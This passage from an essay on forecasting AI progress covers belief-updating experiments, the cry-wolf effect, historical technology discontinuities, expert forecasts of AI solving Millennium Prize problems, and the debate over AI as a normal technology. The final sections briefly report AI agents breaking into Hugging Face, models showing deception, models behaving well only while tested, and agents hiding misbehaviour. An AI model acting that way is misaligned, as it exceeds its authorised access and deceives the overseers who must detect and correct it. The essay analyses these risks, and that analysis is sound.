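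Augenblick and colleagues define the strength of a signal, S, as the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, their participants behaved as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. By this formula, people would treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were about 5. The listener who should go from 5% to 32% after an independent test would therefore reach only about 21%. People would overreact slightly to an announcement with a ratio of 1.125, treating it as if it were about 1.19. These figures are only a rough guide because the card experiment began from even odds, but a follow-up with starting probabilities of a quarter and a third showed the same pattern.

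The researchers argue that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so their estimates lean towards moderate strength. If so, the estimates of people with less experience should lean further towards the middle, and in the card experiments they did.

The pattern also holds outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each event in an imaginary game. A basket changes the odds much more near the end of a game, but the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth.

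For betting and financial markets, nobody knows the correct probabilities, so the researchers compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty they removed. If a price implies a 50% chance and the event then happens, the squared change is 0.5², or 0.25, which equals the uncertainty removed. If the price had gone to 60% and back to 50% first, the squared changes would add up to 0.27. Rational prices should show no such excess on average. In about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before options expired, their prices moved too little or about the right amount. Option prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so this evidence is harder to interpret than that from the experiments.

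People do not always underreact, however. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly show overreaction. Underreaction is more common when the horizon is short and the quantity is persistent, and forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead fit those conditions fairly well. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and signals are noisy, as is the case with much AI news.

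*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers the most plausible link between past hype and underreaction. In its model, people use experience to form an expectation of how strong a signal will be, then adjust only partly to the strength of the actual signal. Someone whose experience of AI news consists mostly of empty promises would start with a low expectation and so give too little weight to a strong test result. The card and urn experiments don't test this extension of the model to AI.

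### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Research on disasters deals more directly with learned distrust. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran a long series of laboratory experiments on the "false alarm effect", the loss of credibility after a threat fails to materialise. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz varied the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and the time available for protection, and tested whether explaining a false alarm restores credibility. Breznitz found the basic effect strong and fairly reliable, but studies of real disasters have produced much less consistent results.

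Tornadoes are a good test because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that are false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after allowing for other differences. However, casualty figures can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, or why.

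*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents put the false alarm ratio in their area at 39%, while the real average for their counties was about 87%. The real ratio predicted neither respondents' estimates nor whether they reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were even slightly more likely to report acting.

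These surveys have weaknesses too. Respondents may misremember or flatter themselves, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every warning had been false, which leaves less variation for detecting an effect. Lim and colleagues also cite a survey of 804 people by Trainor's team, which found that residents of counties with more false alarms did take less protective action, although they were no better at estimating the false-alarm ratio. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk*, another survey on weather emergencies, also goes against the cry-wolf expectation.

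An experiment can control what people have been through. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The game lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, and LeClerc analysed 354 participants. Groups differed in how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting:

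| Computer advises salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | False alarm ratio | False alarm rate | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 90% | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 69% | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 43% | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 19% | 2.76 |

The false alarm rate here is the share of the 42 frost-free nights on which the computer advised salting. It varies far more than the ratio, which is another reason not to judge warnings by the share that fail. The advice at 20% was also wrong nearly two times out of three, but it was still the best because a wasted load of salt costs much less than an icy road.

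Trust fell as false alarms increased, but people's behaviour was only loosely related to their trust. They followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings. Moving from the 20% setting to the 30% setting did not significantly change compliance or decision quality, perhaps because missed freezes also rose from two to six. Telling people the probability of a freeze helped more. At the 20% setting, it cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, and they also followed the advice more closely.

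The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real, but modest and unreliable outside the laboratory. None of these studies tests the error that matters most for AI, in which distrust of one speaker spreads to evidence from other sources. The equivalent for tornadoes would be a resident who has stopped believing the warnings and then ignores a funnel cloud outside the window.

### Did past hype cause the underestimates of AI?

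In 2022, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to four AI advances that then happened. Scepticism learned from failed hype could explain this, but so could at least three other factors.

People may anchor on a slow past rate of progress and adjust too little when progress speeds up. Unlike learned scepticism, this could explain why Cotra and the respondents to the AI Digest survey, who expected rapid progress, still made some forecasts that were too low. Massey and Wu suggest that anchoring helps to explain why people who stated probabilities mostly underreacted, while those who picked a colour changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. But anchoring on slow progress doesn't explain why the superforecasters in 2022 expected far too much carbon capture.

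Unfamiliarity with the field may also lead to underreaction. Someone who doesn't know what a benchmark measures will find it hard to judge how strong a new score is, and will probably treat it as middling. This fits the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, and the superforecasters' later forecasts of task length, which were slightly above the experts'. If memories of AI winters were the main cause, AI specialists should be among the most pessimistic about progress, since they know that history best, but they also know more about the technology, which could hide the effect. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain why the experts' forecasts were too low as well.

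A question can mislead forecasters by giving them an outdated starting figure, as the AI Digest's revenue question did. If respondents had predicted the same growth from an up-to-date figure, the shortfall in their median forecast would have been roughly 40% smaller. No similar flaw is known to explain the low probabilities that forecasters gave in 2022 for mathematics tests and the Olympiad gold medal.

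Anchoring is the best-supported explanation, and unfamiliarity probably added to the superforecasters' errors. There is no direct evidence that learned scepticism contributed. Forecasters didn't mention it in their written reasons, which counts against it a little, though people often don't know why a number feels right to them. The explanations can also overlap, because someone may anchor on a slow trend after seeing those who chose fast ones look foolish last time.

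### A study that would separate the explanations

It would be easy to compare forecasters who mention past hype with those who don't, but the two groups would probably differ in age, expertise and much else. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning who experiences hype. LeClerc's road-salting game is a good model because it controls which false alarms people see.

In one possible experiment, participants would play managers who decide whether to prepare for new machines. Half would spend the early rounds with a manufacturer whose promises mostly fail, and half with one whose promises mostly come true. Everyone would then see a machine from a different manufacturer, which makes no promises. The experimenter would tell them that 5% of such machines work, that an independent test passes 90% of the working ones and 10% of the others, and that this machine passed. Participants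 would then estimate the chance that it works. The correct answer is 32% in both groups, so if those who dealt with the unreliable manufacturer give lower answers, they are applying their distrust to evidence it should not affect.

Researchers could test the rival explanations on the same participants. A random half would first see a chart of slow progress from an unrelated industry, which should lower their answers if anchoring matters. In two further random splits, half would get practice rounds with feedback, to make them familiar with the test, and half would state the chance that the machine fails instead of the chance that it works. Each comparison would use the whole sample, so if answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 500 people would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points.

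Such an experiment could show that distrust spreads, but not that it lowered the 2022 forecasts. To test that, the researchers would have to recruit participants from the 2022 tournament and check whether those whose distrust spread most in the game had also given the lowest probabilities in their AI forecasts.

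## Telling a real break in the trend from another hype cycle

Most AI announcements don't mark a break in the trend, so a forecaster who discounts all of them will usually be right, but will be badly wrong about the few that do. To spot those few, a forecaster needs to measure how far a result departs from earlier progress and know roughly how often such departures happen.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

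A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend far larger than its past rate of progress would produce. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years' worth of progress. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

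AI Impacts counts jumps of at least 10 years and calls those of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the new point clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic:

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
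|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused the 14 large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun from the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

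The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the past. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a steady growth trend for the Royal Navy's largest warships. But the warships' growth had been accelerating, roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

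### What the base rate can support

The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one per decade. That is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers sought out technologies that might have progressed discontinuously. They collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook and Quora, and treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound (AI Impacts, 2019).

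A 1% chance of a jump per decade is a good reason to doubt that any particular AI measure is about to jump. It is a weaker reason to expect that none will, because people follow many measures at once. If 20 unrelated measures each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would be 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). AI measures tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower. Grace also found that large, robust jumps supplied 14% of all progress in the average trend, which someone who assumes smooth progress would miss despite being right in almost every year.

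Jumps and importance are only loosely connected, so the lack of a jump is poor evidence that nothing important has happened. Penicillin caused no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis. The Great Eastern did cause one in ship size, but it lost money for years. Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped. The ratings of chess programs rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

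### Is AI progress lumpy?

Progress is lumpy if a few large advances account for most of it, and smooth if it comes from many small ones. If AI progress is lumpy, one developer could get far ahead of the others with little warning.

Since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, Hanson has argued that AI will progress smoothly. Innovation in most industries consists mainly of small improvements by many firms, and Hanson sees no good reason for AI to be different. A capable system also needs many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single insight can supply. Hanson later added that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way across academic fields, so machine learning doesn't seem to depend more on rare breakthroughs than other research does.

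Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is a special case. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. An AI that was good at AI research could also speed up its own development. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which overtook every earlier version of AlphaGo within weeks by playing against itself, without studying human games. Hanson answered that success at one board game is weak evidence about progress across many tasks.

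Hanson's citation argument is incomplete because citations measure the influence of ideas, and a jump in capability can also come from spending far more on ideas that everybody already has. For example, somebody could probably have built a much larger ship years before Isambard Kingdom Brunel decided to. The essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers the possibility that AI will resemble big ships or buildings more than lasers or nuclear weapons, because it will mostly consist of scaled-up versions of existing systems. That resemblance wouldn't make smooth progress more likely, because in the AI Impacts data, trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with about two for the average trend.

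### A jump or a trend nobody was following

People can see some jumps coming if they track the right measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross the Atlantic and so didn't affect the record for crossing it. Aeroplanes gradually got faster and flew further every few years, and by 1919 one could cover the roughly 1,600 miles in one hop. It crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

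The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was an even clearer case. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace argues that people could have forecast the jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft.

The earlier trend in explosive power gave no warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, which relied on recently discovered physics, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

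When a surprise fit a trend that forecasters had missed, as the transatlantic flight did, they should find that trend and start following it. After a surprise that no chart would have predicted, such as nuclear weapons, they should instead assign more probability to events that lie off every trend.

In both cases they should be slow to assume that the old rate of progress will return. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking, but it fits AI reasonably well, since the length of software task that AI can complete now doubles in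 about half the time it used to.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports what 277 members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to do about them. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, they gave the probability that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by three dates. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his own answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*:

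| By the end of | Median expert | Expert's Brier score if it happens | Mayland | Mayland's Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

One of the seven concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gave a proof that they do. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

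The panel's 60% was for a solution at any time up to the end of 2040, so we can't tell from it whether the experts expected one at about the right time. Someone who expected a solution in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2039 could both have said 60%. The forecast looks about right only in that the experts thought a solution more likely than not, and one came.

If the median expert's 10% is spread evenly over the months from the survey to the end of 2027, about 4 of those 10 percentage points fall before 8 September 2026, which puts the solution at roughly the 4th percentile of that expert's forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster would see an event come this early on about one question in 23, so this result alone doesn't prove miscalibration. The three deadlines count as one test because they all concern the same event. The evidence is stronger when combined with the 2022 tournament, in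 which forecasters also gave low probabilities to mathematical results that AI soon achieved, including the Olympiad gold medal. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030.

### The Clay Institute's fine print

The panel's question may still officially resolve "no" for 2027. Murphy and colleagues made it depend on credible reports of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Five specialists then vote on whether the AI made an original, important contribution that probably would have been impossible without AI. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A proof released in September 2026 could therefore be considered in late 2028 at the earliest.

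Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. If the answer is officially "no", his Brier score for that date will be close to zero and the median expert's will be 0.01, although the mathematics arrived more than a year before the deadline. Forecasters would earn these good scores by reading the rules, and the scores would not measure how well they understood AI. The Forecasting Research Institute may have to decide whether a statement from Clay is enough without a prize.

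The rules probably explain only part of the low forecasts. In August 2025 the 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave 27% to a solution before 2030, with a median date of August 2035. That question required an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper, but not a Clay prize. In May 2026, four months before the proof, traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* also gave 27% to a solution by the end of 2027.

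In their written reasons, many of the panel's doubters noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or thought that current AI could not produce deep new concepts. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The more confident forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of them, within a year or a year and a half. A different company solved one after about 20 months, a delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.7.

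Hassabis had something to sell and the Clay president did not, so a reader who trusted the disinterested expert would have done worse. Mayland asked whether Hassabis tends to exaggerate, then gave his statement more weight than anything else. That is closer to the right method because it relies on the speaker's own record instead of assuming that every executive exaggerates as Elon Musk does.

### Was the Navier–Stokes proof a jump?

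Oddly, the Navier–Stokes proof isn't a discontinuity if progress is measured by counting solved prize problems and the expected rate is one every 26 years. The mathematician Grigori Perelman solved the first in 2002, so the next was due in 2028, and the proof was only about two years early. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. That proof was about 26 years early, a moderate discontinuity. Mayland prefers a slower rate of one per century, because the problems had been open for about a century on average when only one had been solved. At that rate, the two proofs were 76 and 100 years early. But a rate based on a single solution is hardly a trend, so none of these jumps would be robust.

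The underlying mathematics advanced more gradually. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a new approach in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had used it to make a simpler set of fluid equations "blow up", but only with a badly behaved outside force, and the prize required a smooth one. Language models had been proving results in many areas of mathematics since the start of the summer of 2026. Their ability seems to have risen quickly until it passed a threshold that everyone could see, much as the range of aeroplanes did in 1919.

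OpenAI describes a more sudden improvement, a "step change" in the performance of a model it had been training since 28 August. Outsiders can't check how large the step was. OpenAI also chose to spend an estimated several million dollars after hearing a rumour that rivals had solved two of the prize problems. Its willingness to pay for 10,000 agents at once may have brought the proof forward, as Brunel's ambition brought forward a very large ship. The rivals, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had announced related results 12 hours earlier. That fits Hanson's picture of many teams advancing together better than it fits one developer leaping ahead.

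Scientific American noted that many experts imagine the problem without an outside force, so they might regard the solution as a loophole. Buckmaster and Alpöge removed that objection in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no force. For the Riemann proof, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The difficulty of understanding the proof affects what mathematicians gain from it, but it doesn't make the capability any less real.

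### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose even more steeply. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%.

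ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Its maker, ARC Prize, reported that leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Switching to a setup adapted to OpenAI's models raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, to 100%.

Neither benchmark can show a discontinuity of the size AI Impacts looks for. Tier 4 scores rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, and ten years at that rate would be almost 800 points on a 100-point test. A new benchmark also has no earlier trend to depart from, and it usually starts near zero because its designers pick tasks that current models fail. Jumps on tests like these are more usefully measured in months of progress than in years. A model that gained 40 points on Tier 4 in a single release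 would be about six months ahead of the average pace, but confirming that would require scores from every release in between.

ARC-AGI-3 is the stronger candidate for a jump, since its scores rose more in eight months than scores on many benchmarks do in years. But two rival developers reached similar scores on the standard setup in the same month, which suggests that they shared a fast trend. Of the three cases, only the Navier–Stokes proof was reported as a sudden step, and that report came from the developer.

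### How forecasters moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, when progress fell behind the curve in *AI 2027*, and shortened them again in 2026, when progress sped up. Both revisions matched the direction of the evidence, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the group overreacts to every new model.

Forecast dates are also very sensitive to growth rates. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability in August 2025. To reach tasks of 160 hours, about a month of work, that length has to double between eight and nine times. If each doubling takes 210 days, the historical pace, AI gets there in mid-2030. At 135 days, the pace Greenblatt estimated that August, it gets there in late 2028, and at the more recent pace of 3.6 months, in early 2028. A forecaster who sensibly revised the doubling time from 210 to 135 days could therefore move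 the date by almost two years without overreacting.

The expert panel moved much less. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

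| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Fifteen per cent of the experts and superforecasters raised their estimates by more than one level, and 11% lowered them by more than one. The experts' average probability of an impact at level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%, though the group of respondents changed slightly. By Bayes' rule, a rise of that size is the right response to evidence that is 1.14 times as likely if AI will have an impact that large as if it won't. That is very weak evidence to get from nine months of rapid progress.

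That could be underreaction or sound judgment. Impact by 2040 depends on deployment and displacement as well as capability, and the history of automation gives good reasons not to infer one from another. The panel's other long-range forecasts are cautious too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen after 2050 as before.

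Superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. Since superforecasters had also been further off on AI in 2022, this looks like a correction in the right direction. Later surveys will make it clearer whether the correction was large enough. Forecasters who have fully accounted for the evidence can't predict which way they will revise next, so several upward revisions in a row would suggest that they had underreacted each time. The AI Futures Project's reversal is some evidence against such underreaction. The case against the panel is already stronger on capability, because its forecast of task length was almost certainly too low.

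### Signs that were available in advance

The cases suggest five things a forecaster can check before the outcome is clear. The outcomes of these cases were already known, so the checks may work less well on new cases.

The easiest sign to check is whether outsiders can test the result themselves. Anyone with the right software could run the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI released it, while the public waited six years to see Momentum Machines' burger machine at work.

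How much work remains is harder to judge. By 2023 a specialist could have named the one thing Martínez-Zoroa's method still needed to win the Navier–Stokes prize, a smooth outside force. In 2017 self-driving cars could already handle most ordinary driving, but nobody could list the unusual situations they still couldn't handle. A single well-defined obstacle is a much better sign than a system that works "most of the time". But only specialists may be able to tell the two apart, and most of the panel's experts didn't specialize in fluid equations.

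A fast trend heading for a known threshold gave good warning of the intercontinental missile, but the same sign would have failed badly with ships. Around 1860, the trend in warships pointed to ships of unlimited size by the end of the decade, yet about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern. Governments were eager for missiles that could cross an ocean, whereas the Great Eastern never filled its holds. It is therefore worth asking who will pay for a trend to continue.

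Real breaks also tend to lead to further advances soon afterwards. Physicists found a superconductor that worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero in 1986, one above 90 degrees in 1987 and one at around 125 degrees by 1988. In AI mathematics, the Riemann proof followed the Navier–Stokes proof by less than eleven weeks and came from a different company. The burger machine, by contrast, had not led to a second restaurant two years after its public opening. A technology can be both a real break and part of a hype cycle, because a genuine advance in capability can inflate expectations about products. Researchers have also studied superconductors, for instance, as an example of hype.

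The most useful sign of a real break in deployment is paid use that keeps growing after the first trials. Waymo's rides kept growing, while the number of Flippy robots in use fell even as Miso announced new versions. AI companies also pass this test because their revenue has grown, but employment figures for secretaries and drivers show no comparable break.

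## What the automation record implies for forecasts of AI risk

The slow spread of automation reassures some people about AI risk as well as about jobs. An AI risk forecast is a stated probability or date for serious harm from AI, from a major accident to human extinction. The reassuring argument about such forecasts goes like this:

1. Automation arrives later than people predict.
2. Serious harm from AI requires wide automation.
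3. So serious harm will come later than people predict, or be smaller.

The histories of secretaries, burger robots and self-driving cars support the first premise fairly well for deployment and displacement, but only weakly for capability. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that harm depends on deployment.

Even if both premises are true, they support the claim that the risk will come later much better than the claim that it is smaller. Suppose someone in 2026 expects automation to reach a dangerous level in 2040. Doubling the 14-year wait moves the date to 2054, which makes harm by 2050 much less likely. But harm at some point becomes less likely only if people use the extra 14 years to prepare.

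### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case for the second premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on progress stalling. They think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment.

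"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a new AI method to its effects into stages, each of which can only go so fast. Developers have to turn the method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but that took over two decades because safety limited how much driving each version could do. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

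Failures in sensitive settings slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that organisations will give AI power gradually, and only after it has behaved well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

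The argument is weakest for an AI that behaves well during early tests because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

### Who has to adopt AI first

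The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital has to approve and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the adopters that matter most in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario, are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own new model for AI research immediately, however slowly hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

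In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to some of their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counts of users reveal little about what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the surveys measured very different things, and that nobody has a good measure of deployment even in medicine.

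This reply works for doctors but not for AI companies. If AI can speed up its own development, a single company might produce a far more powerful system while most organisations are still learning to use the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such self-improvement would not overcome obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world experiments and for permission to act. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an AI could gain dangerous power without many organisations giving it that power.

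In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions of what AI would be like in 2026. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This fits the automation record well. Harm is also an effect on society, so this is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of harm, including forecasts that it will be small.

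### Harms that need few users

Cost held up burger robots, while unusual situations on the road and the need for permission in each new city held up robotaxis. Someone misusing AI can ignore most of these obstacles, because an attack doesn't have to make a profit, satisfy a regulator or win over thousands of customers. An accident inside a laboratory can happen without any outside user. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

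The risk of misuse rises with the number of people who attempt it. Suppose 100 groups want to use AI for a serious cyberattack, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 1% adoption rate is enough for a disaster, even though it would ruin a company that makes kitchen robots. Misuse depends on the most determined and capable attackers, unlike job losses, which depend on what typical employers do.

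Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of slow diffusion, accept this distinction. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) agreed with their essay about jobs but not about risk. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that they had made two separate arguments. The first is that jobs change slowly because diffusion is slow. The second is that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't infer from slow diffusion that misuse is unlikely.

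Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism about AI misuse on the history of computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These tools have mostly helped defenders, who have fuller access to their own systems and can fix a flaw before anybody exploits it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this will continue, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

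Slow deployment may even increase this risk. A hospital has to find money for a new defensive tool, install it and train its staff, while an attacker can use the same model the day it comes out. The delay between capability and deployment protects call-centre workers but gives attackers a head start over anyone who adopts defences slowly.

Biological attacks are a mixed case, because AI may make information easier to get but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. These requirements can slow an attacker, much as the cost of machinery slowed the burger robots, and governments can make them harder to meet by tightening controls on materials.

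In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also argue that recent incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody would have heard about an agent that hid its misbehaviour well.

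### Sorting risks by their dependence on deployment

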